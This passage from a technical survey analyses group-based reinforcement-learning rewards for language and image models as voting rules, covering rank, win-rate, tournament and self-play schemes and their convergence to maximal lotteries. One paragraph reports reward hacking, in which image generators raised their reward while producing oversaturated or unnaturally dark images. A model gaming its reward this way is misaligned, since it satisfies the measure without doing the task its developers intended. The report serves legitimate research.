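Pareto dominance compares rollouts without weighting the rewards. One rollout dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. If rewards are voters and ties are abstentions, dominance is a unanimous vote. In the example above, X and Y both dominate Z, but neither dominates the other. GRPO and GDPO also rank X and Y above Z, because any weighted sum with positive weights ranks a rollout above those it dominates. They disagree only about the order of X and Y, where the rewards conflict.

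Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, use dominance to recover information that an earlier method, GD²PO, discards. GD²PO normalizes each reward separately and ignores any rollout that is above average on one reward and below average on another. In the example it ignores Y, whose normalized rewards are −0.71 and 1.07. GPDPO also leaves Y out of the ordinary update, but it notices that Y dominates Z. It then adds a loss for each dominance relation that involves an ignored rollout:

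loss = −ln σ(b × [u(better) − u(worse)])

Here b is a constant, and u is the average change in the log-probability of a rollout's tokens since the model generated it. The loss falls as the better rollout becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Only the ignored rollouts receive updates from this loss, so here it raises the probability of Y and uses Z as a fixed reference point.

GD²PO's decision to ignore a rollout depends heavily on the rest of its group. When Xu, Chen and colleagues kept a rollout fixed and enlarged its group from four to 64, the decision changed in 16% of cases with two rewards and 27% with three. Dominance between two rollouts can't change with the group, because it depends only on their own rewards. The ignored rollouts were also often useful. With two rewards, 23% of them matched the structure of the correct answer, and 88% dominated or were dominated by another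 rollout in the group.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models to use tools, with rewards for correctness and length and, in half the runs, format. Accuracy on the 597 questions of the API-Bank test was:

| Method | 1.7B, two rewards | 4B, two rewards | 1.7B, three rewards | 4B, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.47% | 64.82% | 59.80% | 64.15% |
| GDPO | 60.97% | 65.49% | 61.14% | 62.31% |
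| GD²PO | 62.48% | 64.66% | 62.48% | 63.32% |
| GPDPO | 64.99% | 66.00% | 63.32% | 65.33% |

GPDPO scored highest in all four settings. GDPO beat GRPO in three, by at most 1.3 points, and scored 1.8 points lower in the fourth. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the number of questions alone gives a standard error of about two points, so most of these differences could be chance. Another test supports choosing the extra pairs by dominance. When Xu, Chen and colleagues chose them by the sum of the rewards instead, accuracy for the smaller model with two rewards fell from 64.99% to 61.81%, slightly below that of the method with no extra pairs. This suggests that the gain came from using pairs on which the rewards agree, not just from using more pairs, but this result also comes from a single run.

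## The voting rules inside rank, win-rate and tournament advantages

Some group-based methods keep only the order of the rewards, and others use a pairwise judge instead of scalar rewards. Both kinds still need a number for each rollout, which can come from its rank, its win rate or its place in a tournament. The choice among these matters most when preferences form a cycle. In the three-response example, where A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with 0.7, and C beats A with 0.6, some of these methods can make any of the three responses the winner.

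### Evenly spaced ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is better at ordering responses than at measuring the gaps between them. Their method, group ordinal policy optimization, sorts a group's rollouts by reward and gives them evenly spaced advantages:

advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (K − 1)

GOPO gives the best rollout an advantage of 2 and the worst an advantage of −2. In the group of four with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, GRPO's advantages are 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18, while GOPO's are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. GOPO therefore reinforces the second rollout even though that rollout's reward equals the group mean.

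A positional voting rule awards fixed points for each place on a ballot, and Borda's rule is the positional rule with evenly spaced points. GOPO applies Borda's rule to a single ballot, the reward model's ranking, so it changes the spacing of the rollouts but not their order. Without ties, a rollout's average advantage over many groups is 4 × (p − ½), where p is its chance of outscoring another rollout from the same model by any margin. The rank-to-reward conversion for listwise judges gives exactly half of GOPO's advantages, so it is the same rule.

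An idealised Bradley–Terry fit to the three-response example ranks A first and ties B with C. GOPO's formula has no rule for ties, so the way the code sorts equal rewards determines which of B and C gets 0 and which gets −2.

Choi and colleagues used GOPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on groups of eight responses, and GPT-5 compared the models' responses with those of GRPO models at the same training step. For the 8B model, GOPO won 57% of the comparisons on summaries and 53% on chat, averaged over eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. Its win rate on the 4B model's summaries had fallen to 51% by the end of training. GOPO typically reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, and its responses at that point were about as good as the final GRPO model's.

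Part of this speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, the mean squared size of the random part of GOPO's gradient is 4(K + 1) / (3(K − 1)) times GRPO's for a group of K responses, or 1.71 times for a group of eight. They also find that GOPO moves the model away from its reference copy faster than GRPO does. Comparing the two methods at equal steps therefore partly compares their step sizes, and a GRPO run with a higher learning rate would be a useful control.

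Ranking by a learned reward alone can put a wrong answer first. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ranking rollouts by correctness, then ordering equally correct ones with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. In voting terms this is a serial dictatorship, where one voter decides and the next only breaks ties. In the paper's example, three of six rollouts are correct, but a wrong one has the highest process score. GOPO would give that rollout an advantage of 2 if it ranked by process score, while G3PO gives it −0.4.

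G3PO uses GOPO's formula but averages tied ranks. If A, B and C are equally correct and the process scores follow the Bradley–Terry fit, A gets an advantage of 2, and B and C get −1 each. The advantages stay between −2 and 2 for any group size, whereas GRPO gives a lone correct rollout in a group of 64 an advantage of 7.9.

G3PO scored 59.5% on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, compared with 57.7% for GRPO and 54.7% for GOPO. On medical questions, it scored 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO. However, GRPO had no process scores, and GOPO had no correctness reward. Pronesti and colleagues report that G3PO also beat weighted sums and GDPO when these used the same two rewards as G3PO, which is better evidence that the ordering itself helps.

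### Average win probabilities and counted wins

With a pairwise judge, the simplest reward is a rollout's average probability of beating the others in its group:

reward of i = sum of P(i beats j) over the other rollouts j / (K − 1)

This is the Borda score against the group. In the three-response example, the rewards are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.45. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.10, −0.05 and −0.05, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

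*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators with a reward that looks almost the same, but it replaces each probability with 1 if the judge prefers image i and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then the share of rivals that image i beats, which is its Copeland score divided by K − 1. In the example, all three rewards are 0.5, so the group has no effect on the model.

Counted wins follow Copeland's rule only if the judge always picks the more likely winner. If the judge samples its verdict, so that it picks A over B on 80% of calls, the counted wins are noisy estimates of the Borda scores. In the example, 36% of the sampled sets of verdicts are cycles and give no signal. Averaged over all sets, the normalized advantages are about 0.24, −0.12 and −0.12, in the same proportions as the Borda advantages. Changing the judge's sampling temperature can therefore change the voting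 rule.

Wang, Li and colleagues wanted to stop a form of reward hacking in which the reward kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They blame an "illusory advantage", which arises when GRPO divides nearly equal scores by their tiny standard deviation. They argue that win rates are more spread out than the scores.

That argument seems incomplete, because Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives both sets of advantages the same spread. A judge that consistently ranks eight nearly identical images also gives them win rates from 0 to 1, as it would for eight very different ones. Win rates must help for another reason, perhaps because the judge's choices are more reliable than small differences in score. Wang, Li and colleagues report a 5.84% overall improvement on their own image-generation test, including 12.69% on rendering text and 12.04%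 on logical reasoning. Switching to win rates also meant switching to a pairwise judge, so these gains don't show the effect of the rule alone.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, give a win a value γ between ½ and 1, a tie ½ and a loss 1 − γ. The softer values don't restore the size of the majority, because γ is the same for every win. Over a full set of comparisons,

reward = ½ + (2γ − 1) × (Copeland score / (K − 1) − ½)

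so the order is still Copeland's, and dividing by the standard deviation removes γ altogether.

Their system uses the judge only when a checker marks every rollout right or every rollout wrong, since such groups otherwise give GRPO no training signal. To save calls, the judge compares each new rollout with only three earlier ones, the current best, median and worst. A Bradley–Terry fit with a small penalty on large values then converts the judge's verdicts into rewards. In groups of up to four, all pairs are compared, and the cycle in the example gives three equal rewards. In larger groups, some pairs are never compared, so the ranking can depend on which rollouts finish first. Zhou and colleagues report average gains of 7.6% on mathematics and coding over training with the checker alone, and 27% to 41% faster training. Most of that improvement could come from using groups that would otherwise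 provide no signal, whatever the voting rule.

*From Perception to Punchline* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write memes using Expected Borda Count, which scores each meme by its expected number of wins against the other candidates. This method does use probabilities, but they come from a scalar reward model, so they cannot contain a cycle, and the count ranks the memes exactly as the scalar rewards do. For the idealised fit to the three-response example, the expected wins are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. These match the true Borda counts because the fit preserves every response's average win rate.

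The quality of the underlying model matters more here than the counting. On five meme templates with 10 to 15 memes each, a reward model based on Keye-VL-8B agreed well with human rankings, with a Kendall correlation of 0.77 or 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement). For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. After reinforcement learning, human ratings of the memes rose from 2.68 to 2.83 out of 5 for humor and fell from 2.90 to 2.79 for originality.

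### Comparison with one reference response

Comparing every pair is expensive, so some systems compare each rollout only with a reference response:

reward of i = P(i beats the reference)

Jia and colleagues' Writing-Zero (2025) draws a reference at random and gives each rollout a positive or negative advantage according to the result. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, point out that the performance lost through this shortcut has no explicit measurement. In the three-response example, the reference decides everything:

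| Reference | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | C, A, B |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | B, C, A |

The response that beats the reference always wins. Averaging the three rows gives 0.57, 0.47 and 0.47, which is the Borda ranking again. Redrawing the reference from the group at every step therefore gives Borda's rule on average, with much more noise. If the reference stays fixed throughout training, its effect never averages out. Xu, Ruis and colleagues likewise found that AlpacaEval rankings changed with the baseline.

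A reference can also be too weak or too strong. If every rollout beats it and the system records only wins and losses, all the advantages are zero.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version for travel-planning agents. The model writes the reference response, called the anchor, by always picking the most likely next token, and it writes the other rollouts by random sampling. A judge compares each of these rollouts with the anchor and scores both, and the system ranks the group by these scores. Zhang and colleagues note that this measures how far a rollout exceeds the anchor but can miss small differences between two rollouts that the judge never compares directly.

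### Knockouts, Swiss rounds and the draw

A knockout needs K − 1 comparisons, but its result can depend on who meets whom. With three responses, two play the first match and the third waits for the winner, so there are three possible draws. The last three columns give each response's chance of winning if the judge samples its verdicts:

| First match | Waiting | Winner by majority verdicts | A | B | C |
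|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| B against C | A | A | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| C against A | B | B | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| Average over draws | – | – | 44% | 26% | 30% |

With majority verdicts, the response that sits out the first match always wins, because in a cycle of three it beats the winner of that match. If the draw is random, each response wins a third of the time. Each response's average advantage is then zero, as under Copeland's rule, but each group strongly reinforces one response and discourages another only because of the draw.

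A double-elimination tournament, which eliminates a response only after two defeats, doesn't fix this. If C sits out the first match, A beats B and then loses to C. A beats B again in the losers' bracket and loses to C again in the final. A Swiss tournament pairs responses with equal records for a fixed number of rounds. If sitting out counts as a win, C is also first after two rounds. A third round would let every pair meet and produce the three-way tie.

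Zhang and colleagues prefer a seeded knockout. They first rank the group by comparison with the anchor, then pair the highest seed with the lowest, and so on. The seeding stops good rollouts from eliminating each other early, but in the example it makes the result depend on the anchor. If the anchor is B, the seeding is A, B, C. A gets a bye as top seed while B beats C, and then A beats B. If the anchor is A, C wins, and if it is C, B wins. These are the same winners as in the table of references, so the knockout doesn't correct the anchor ranking.

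These problems are smaller without a cycle. A Condorcet winner wins a knockout under any draw if the judge always follows the majority, although the lower places can still be wrong. In a random draw of eight, the second-best rollout has a 43% chance of missing the final because it is in the same half as the best, which good seeding prevents.

ArenaRL converts the final places into evenly spaced rewards and normalizes them as GRPO does. The reward is 1 − place / (K − 1), with places numbered from 0. With groups of 16, the trained agent's responses won 41.8% of comparisons with a baseline on travel planning, while those of the GRPO agent won 16.4%. On research reports, the win rates were 64.3% for ArenaRL and 25.2% for GRPO. These rates count only valid answers, which ArenaRL's agent produced 99% of the time and GRPO's agent 17% of the time.

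The tournament is probably not the only cause of such large gains. ArenaRL's judge received the agents' reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's rewards depended only on the final answers. With groups of two, where every format reduces to a single comparison, ArenaRL still reached 20.8% on travel planning, compared with 16.4% before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Max, the judge during training, was also one of the two final judges. The final verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time.

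### Repeating the tournament

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, reduce the effect of the draw by running several tournaments on the same rollouts. In the simplest version:

1. Shuffle the rollouts and pair them.
2. Give the winner of each pair one point and advance it to the next round, until one rollout remains.
3. Repeat with M fresh draws and add up the points.
4. Rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and add a reward for correct formatting.

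One tournament with eight rollouts gives 3 points to the winner, 2 to the other finalist, 1 to each losing semifinalist and 0 to the rest. In another version, the judge sees four rollouts at once and advances two.

As M grows, the scores approach each rollout's expected number of wins in a random draw. In the example, where one response sits out the first round of each draw, sampled verdicts give A 0.84 expected wins, C 0.60 and B 0.56. A comes first, as under Borda's rule, but C beats B, whereas Borda's rule ties them. More repeats don't remove this difference, because a rollout plays again only if it wins, so the early winners' later opponents count for more than they would in a round robin. With majority verdicts, the expected points are equal, so any difference in the totals comes from the luck of the draws, and the rescaling stretches that difference to the full range from 0 to 1.

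Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports. The table gives overall scores for the version with pairs:

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
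| 8 tournaments | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |

The pattern looks like variation between runs, since most results come from a single run and there is no obvious reason why three tournaments should be best after one epoch and worst after two. Yang and colleagues instead read it as evidence that the best number of repeats changes during training. Their headline gain of 4.52 points compares the best of ten tournament settings, which scored 55.09 with four rollouts per call and eight repeats, with single runs of the other methods. The ten settings average 51.8 after two epochs, only about a point above the 50.57 for all pairs and the 50.71 for GDPO. Qwen2.5-72B was also the judge in both training and evaluation.

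### Several preference dimensions

The remaining scheme keeps pairwise preferences but doesn't reduce them to one win rate. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL), use the General Preference Model, whose score for a pair is a weighted sum over k dimensions. In each dimension, they average a rollout's scores against the others and normalize the averages within the group. They then add the dimensions up:

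advantage of i = Σ λ(d) × [average score of i in dimension d − group mean] / σ(d)

Here λ(d) is the dimension's weight for the prompt and σ(d) is the standard deviation of the average scores within the group. The group mean is always zero, because each pair's score counts positively for one rollout and negatively for the other.

With one dimension and a weight of 1, this is GRPO with the average pairwise score as the reward. With several dimensions, GPRL also ranks rollouts by their average total score if σ(d) is the same in every dimension, because σ(d) then factors out of the sum. Average scores are similar to Borda scores but use log-odds instead of probabilities. In the three-response example, the average scores are 0.49 for A, −0.27 for B and −0.22 for C, so A still ranks first and C is slightly ahead of B.

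Normalization changes the relative influence of dimensions with different spreads, as it does in GDPO. Suppose A leads B and C by 0.6 in one dimension, where B and C tie, and B leads A and C by 0.1 in another, where A and C tie. With equal weights, the average total scores are 0.55 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.35 for C. After normalization, A and B tie at 0.71, because B's small lead now counts as much as A's large one. Two preference models that predict the same win probabilities can therefore produce different advantages if they divide the scores differently between dimensions. This is also why GPRL has no single answer for the three-response example.

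Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval. GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward scored 41.92%, GPRL with one dimension 44.21%, and GPRL with three dimensions 56.51%. The 2.29-point gain from GRPO to one-dimensional GPRL suggests that average pairwise scores alone helped only a little. The 12.3-point gain from one dimension to three also includes the effect of a controller that lowers a dimension's weight when it starts to dominate the variation between rollouts, which has nothing to rebalance when there is only one dimension. The controller added 3.67 points by the third epoch, which leaves about 8.6 for the extra dimensions and their normalization.

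Using a single normalization for all dimensions, instead of a separate one for each, lowered the score by roughly four points and lengthened the average response from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. This fits Umer and colleagues' view that separate normalization stops the model from pursuing one easy quality such as length. But separate normalization can also amplify a dimension that is mostly noise, and they acknowledge that it will amplify any bias in the preference model.

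### What fewer comparisons lose

The next table gives the number of comparisons each format needs and, for the formats that Zhang and colleagues tested with groups of eight, the trained agent's win rate on travel planning:

| Format | Comparisons for K rollouts | K = 8 | K = 64 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | K − 1 | 7 | 63 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | (K/2) × log₂K | 12 | 192 | 28.3% |
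| Double elimination | about 2K − 2 | 14 | 126 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 2K − 2 | 14 | 126 | 32.5% |
| Three live opponents | 3K − 6 | 18 | 186 | – |
| Round robin | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 | 32.9% |

Judging each pair in both orders, as ArenaRL does, doubles the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout estimates advantages almost as accurately as the round robin with half the calls. Their evidence is indirect because they compare the trained agents' win rates, not the rankings each format produced. With 250 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, which is too large to tell the top three formats apart. The seeded knockout beat the round robin on place searches, 69.9% to 66.3%, but that test had only 50 prompts.

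*WATERFALL* (2026), a paper on evolving reward functions, directly compares the rankings from different tournament formats. In its larger comparison, a Swiss tournament costing $8.48 and a round robin costing $15.40 agreed on the top three candidates. King-of-the-hill, in which the current winner meets one challenger after another, cost $2.97, but in a smaller comparison it selected a different candidate from the other two formats. In the three-response example, it always picks the last challenger. Agreement on the top three places in one comparison is limited evidence, and the candidates weren't rollouts for a single prompt.

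Formats that use few comparisons look good when the judge is fairly consistent. If the judge had no cycles or noise, merge sort would recover the complete ranking of eight rollouts with at most 17 comparisons. With a cycle, making fewer comparisons adds error and also determines which pairwise majority goes unobserved, and therefore which response ranks first.

The number of judge calls is also an imperfect measure of running time. In Yang and colleagues' runs, one tournament needed a quarter as many calls as comparing every pair but took two thirds as long (59.65 hours against 88.59), possibly because each round can't start until the previous one ends. Sampling opponents doesn't always reduce the number of calls. Song, Xie and colleagues describe a setup that compares each of eight rollouts with four sampled opponents. This takes 32 comparisons, while a full round robin takes 28.

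Their solution is to train a judge on pairwise data but have it score responses one at a time. This needs eight evaluations for eight rollouts, and it cut judging time per training step from 560 seconds with a pairwise judge to 210 seconds. GPRL's preference model also needs only one pass per rollout and, unlike averaged single scores, can represent a cycle.

### From scheme to rule

| Scheme | Reward or advantage | Voting rule | Three-response example |
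|---|---|---|---|
| GOPO | 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (K − 1) | Borda points from one ballot | A first; arbitrary order for B and C |
| G3PO | GOPO's formula with tied ranks averaged | Serial dictatorship, correctness first | A gets 2, B and C −1, if equally correct |
| Average win probability | mean of P(i beats j) | Borda within the group | +0.10, −0.05, −0.05 |
| Expected Borda Count | sum of σ(r(i) − r(j)) | Borda from a scalar reward | 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9 expected wins |
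| Pref-GRPO | wins / (K − 1) | Copeland, or noisy Borda if verdicts are sampled | No signal with majority verdicts |
| Reasoning Arena | Bradley–Terry fit to wins against three opponents | Copeland if every pair meets | No signal with majority verdicts |
| One reference | P(i beats the reference) | Ranking by a single opponent | The response that beats the reference |
| ArenaRL | 1 − place / (K − 1) | Knockout seeded by the anchor | The response that beats the anchor |
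| Tournament-GRPO | points from M random draws, rescaled | Expected wins in a random knockout, for large M | A, C, B with sampled verdicts; a tie with majority verdicts |
| GPRL | Σ λ(d) × average score in d / σ(d) | Weighted sum of Borda-like scores | Depends on how the model divides the scores |

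## What repeated policy updates converge to

The voting rule that scores a single group does not fully determine the result of a whole training run. When the rewards are average win probabilities, each update follows Borda's rule, but the opponents are sampled from the model in training, so each update changes the opponents for the next one. A response can become more likely for many steps because it beats a weak opponent, then become less likely once the model rarely produces that opponent.

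This can happen without a cycle. In the earlier example, three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so A is the Condorcet winner but B has the higher Borda score. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, B wins 63% of its comparisons with the policy's own responses, A wins 57% and C wins 30%. B's probability therefore grows fastest at first. Once C's probability falls below 20%, A has a higher win rate than B and starts to catch up. Without a constraint on how far the policy can move, A ends with all the probability. A scalar reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank B first throughout, because its rewards don't change when the policy does.

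### The mixture where updates stop

The three-response example has no Condorcet winner to find. Write a, b and c for the model's current probabilities of A, B and C. The win rates against the model's own responses are

A: 0.5a + 0.8b + 0.4c

B: 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.7c

C: 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5c

The average win rate, weighted by a, b and c, is always one half, because every win for one response is a loss for another. An update raises the probability of responses with win rates above one half and lowers the probability of those below it. When a = 1/3, b = 1/6 and c = 1/2, all three win rates are exactly 0.5, so the expected update is zero. These are the probabilities of the maximal lottery, and no other mixture of all three responses gives an expected update of zero. A model that always answers A is also stationary, but only because it never samples C, which beats A.

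The calculation assumes that the advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation. If they are, and the judge returns probabilities for groups of two, a 60% win counts as much as an 80% win, and the stationary mixture moves to one third each. If the judge instead samples its verdicts, larger majorities win more often, and the original lottery is stationary again.

### One model playing itself

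*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) derives win-rate rewards from game theory. It starts with a game in which two models compete to produce the response a judge prefers. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the equilibrium strategies are maximal lotteries. A standard way to find an equilibrium is to train both models with a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The two models' time-averaged strategies then approach an equilibrium.

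Swamy and colleagues showed that one model is enough. Because A's margin over B is the negative of B's margin over A, two models that start out identical receive the same losses, make the same updates and stay identical, so the second is unnecessary. In practice, their method (SPO) samples several responses from one model, compares every pair and rewards each response with its share of wins. They prove that after T rounds, the average of the model's successive distributions is within 2 × regret / T of the lottery, where regret is the algorithm's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy.

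The SPO experiments used simulated control tasks instead of language models. When preferences were made cyclic by combining groups with different tastes, SPO consistently approached the lottery, while training on a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. The SPO paper compares reward modelling to Copeland's rule, but the comparison is accurate only for majority labels.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the idea to language models. Their method, SPPO, aims for the update

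new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(η × win rate of y)

where η sets the step size and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. For each prompt, the current model generates K responses, and a preference model estimates their win rates against each other. SPPO then trains the model so that the change in each response's log-probability is close to η × (win rate − ½). Wu and colleagues show that this is closely related to an ordinary policy gradient with the win rate as the reward and a constant baseline.

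Training with 60,000 prompts and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters raised a 7B Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.53%. This is good evidence that win rates are a useful reward, but it isn't evidence that the model reached a maximal lottery, since training on nearly consistent preferences could produce the same gain.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, and its variants, including SPO, approximate a voting rule called maximal lotteries. A model that reached the maximal lottery would share its properties, such as always choosing a Condorcet winner when one exists, but a particular checkpoint has them only if training has converged to that lottery.

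### Why training circles the lottery

Being stationary does not make a mixture attracting. Let p(y) be the lottery's probability of y and π(y) the model's. The KL divergence from the model to the lottery, Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / π(y)), is zero only when the two are equal. One SPPO update changes it by

ln[Σ π(y) × exp(η × win rate of y)] − η × Σ p(y) × win rate of y

The last sum is the lottery's win rate against the model. In the three-response example it is always one half, because the lottery breaks even against each response. The logarithm is at least η/2, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the average win rate is one half. So even with perfect estimates of the win rates, the divergence never falls, and an update moves the model further from the lottery whenever the win rates differ.

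With very small steps, the divergence hardly changes, and the model moves around the lottery in a nearly closed loop. When A is common, C gains because it beats A. B then gains because it beats C, and A returns because it beats B. Near the lottery, a loop with η = 1 takes about 63 updates and ends about 37% further from the lottery than it started, compared with about 630 updates and about 3% for η = 0.1. A plain policy gradient moves at different speeds, but near the lottery it also circles without getting closer.

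*Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (Laslier and Laslier, 2013) proves a similar result for an urn of coloured balls. Each colour is an option, and for every pair of options one always beats the other. In each round, someone draws two balls at random and adds a ball of the winning colour. Options with zero probability in the lottery die out. If all the options have positive probability, however, their shares never settle (with probability one), so the process doesn't determine how often to use each option.

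Drawing three balls fixes this. The first two compete, the winner meets the third, and the urn gains a ball of the final winner's colour. The shares then converge to the lottery. This suggests that a knockout can be more stable over a whole run than a round robin, although the winner in a single group depends on which responses meet first. It doesn't show that larger groups fix win-rate rewards, since a response's expected win rate is the same against seven random opponents as against one. The theorem may not carry over to language models, because each added ball changes the urn's proportions less than the one before, and the proof covers only judges who give the same verdict on a pair every time.

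### The average policy and the final one

Although the policy keeps moving around the loop, its average over the loop is the lottery. With very small steps, a response's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to its win rate against the current policy minus one half. The log-probability returns to its starting value after a complete loop, so the response's win rate must average exactly one half over the loop. A response's win rate against a mixture is the average of its win rates against the parts, so every response also wins half the time against the average policy, and no response beats it.

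The guarantees for SPO and SPPO apply only to this average. For SPPO, the remaining error shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. Huang and colleagues extend the guarantee to a preference model that changes during training, provided it settles quickly enough, but their result also covers only the average.

Developers normally deploy the final model. To deploy the average policy instead, they could keep the old checkpoints and pick one at random for each response, or train a new model to imitate the mixture. *NashPG* (2025), a paper on training agents for games, lists the storage and extra training as drawbacks of methods whose guarantees apply only to the average policy. Averaging the checkpoints' weights takes fewer resources, but it generally doesn't average their output probabilities. If a model is still cycling between responses when training ends, the one it favours depends on the stopping time,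 much as the winner of a knockout between cyclic rivals depends on the draw.

### Anchoring the model to a reference

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when repeated training oscillates. They study Identity Preference Optimization, which maximizes a model's win rate against sampled responses minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In their version, each round produces

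new policy ∝ current policy^α × fixed reference^(1 − α) × exp(β × win rate)

A policy here is the model's distribution over responses. A fraction λ of the opponents comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. When α and λ are both 1, the update is the SPPO update.

Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each majority is ½ + m, and both the reference and the fixed source give them equal probabilities. Equal probabilities are then a stationary point, and Chen and colleagues prove that the model oscillates around it instead of converging if

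α² + m²β²λ² / 3 > 1

With α = 1, this holds for any positive β and λ. For Condorcet's three voters, m is 1/6, and with α = 0.9 the oscillation starts only when βλ exceeds about 4.5. A modest pull towards a fixed reference can therefore stabilize training, as can smaller updates or more opponents from a fixed source. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any preferences, cyclic or not, training converges from every starting point if α and βλ are small enough.

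Chen and colleagues tested the formula on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people scored on several attributes. For each pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This gave 118 sets of four responses with cycles, and the simulated policies fluctuated more on these sets as α or βλ rose. The experiment supports the theory, but they applied the formula directly and did not train a language model on these preferences. Picking attributes at random helps to create cycles, so the count of 118 is weak evidence of how common they are.

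On preferences that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the same settings drove the policy towards a single response. Chen and colleagues call this collapse and treat it as a failure. But the maximal lottery also puts all its probability on one response when there is a Condorcet winner, even one that wins by only 51 to 49. A developer who wants varied answers therefore has reason to object to the lottery as a target, not only to the training method.

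An anchor also changes where training ends. In the three-response example, suppose the reference gives each response a probability of one third and the objective is the win rate minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. The equilibrium probabilities are:

| Strength of the anchor, τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
| 0.1 | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% |
| 0.01 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
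| No anchor | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |

With τ = 0.1, A is the most likely response, as under Borda's rule, although the lottery gives C the highest probability. A weaker anchor brings the equilibrium closer to the lottery, but training then needs smaller steps to converge.

Replacing the reference periodically can remove this bias. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains agents for games with hidden information using Regularized Nash Dynamics, which trains against a fixed reference, then makes the current policy the new reference and repeats. The sequence of equilibria converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, whereas a reference that never changes leaves a permanent error.

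Regularized Nash Dynamics avoids the oscillation that Chen and colleagues found when the reference is refreshed every round (α = 1), because it lets training settle before each replacement. The new policy then depends on win rates against itself rather than against the old policy, which reverses the inequality that pushed SPPO outwards. In the three-response example, the KL divergence from the lottery is 0.087 when all responses start with equal probabilities. Letting training settle twice with τ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.038 and then 0.019. Two SPPO updates of the same strength (η = 10) raise it to 0.207 and then 0.376.

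*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also proves that the final policy converges, for a version of Nash learning with a carefully chosen step size. These proofs assume that training can set the probability of each response separately. A neural network shares its weights between responses and prompts, so the proofs give a reason to try an anchor but don't guarantee that it will work.

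Occasional random changes can have a similar effect. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) studies an urn with a fixed number of balls, each labeled with an option. In most rounds, a random voter draws two balls and relabels the one with the option they like less to match the other. In the other rounds, a random ball gets a random label. If the urn is large enough and random labels are rare enough, the mix of balls stays close to the maximal lottery most of the time.

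One of Brandl and Brandt's simulations used 900 voters and four options. Three of the options form the same cycle as the three-response example, with margins 5/9 as large, and the fourth loses to all of them. The maximal lottery is therefore 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0, and the proportions in an urn of 50,000 balls approached it. Without the random labels, all but one of the options would eventually disappear for good. A response could similarly disappear in language-model training if it becomes so unlikely that it never appears in a group. Brandl and Brandt also note that if nobody relabels the balls and the urn starts with equal numbers of each option, the options win in proportion to their Borda scores. The process leads to a maximal lottery instead because relabeling changes the opponents each option faces.

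### What subtracting the group mean does

So far the reward has been a win rate. When each rollout is compared with all the others, the rewards in a group always average one half, so GRPO subtracts the same constant every time, which is harmless. Other rewards that depend on the group don't have a constant mean. A diversity reward, for example, may score each rollout by how much it differs from the others, so the mean depends on how varied the group is.

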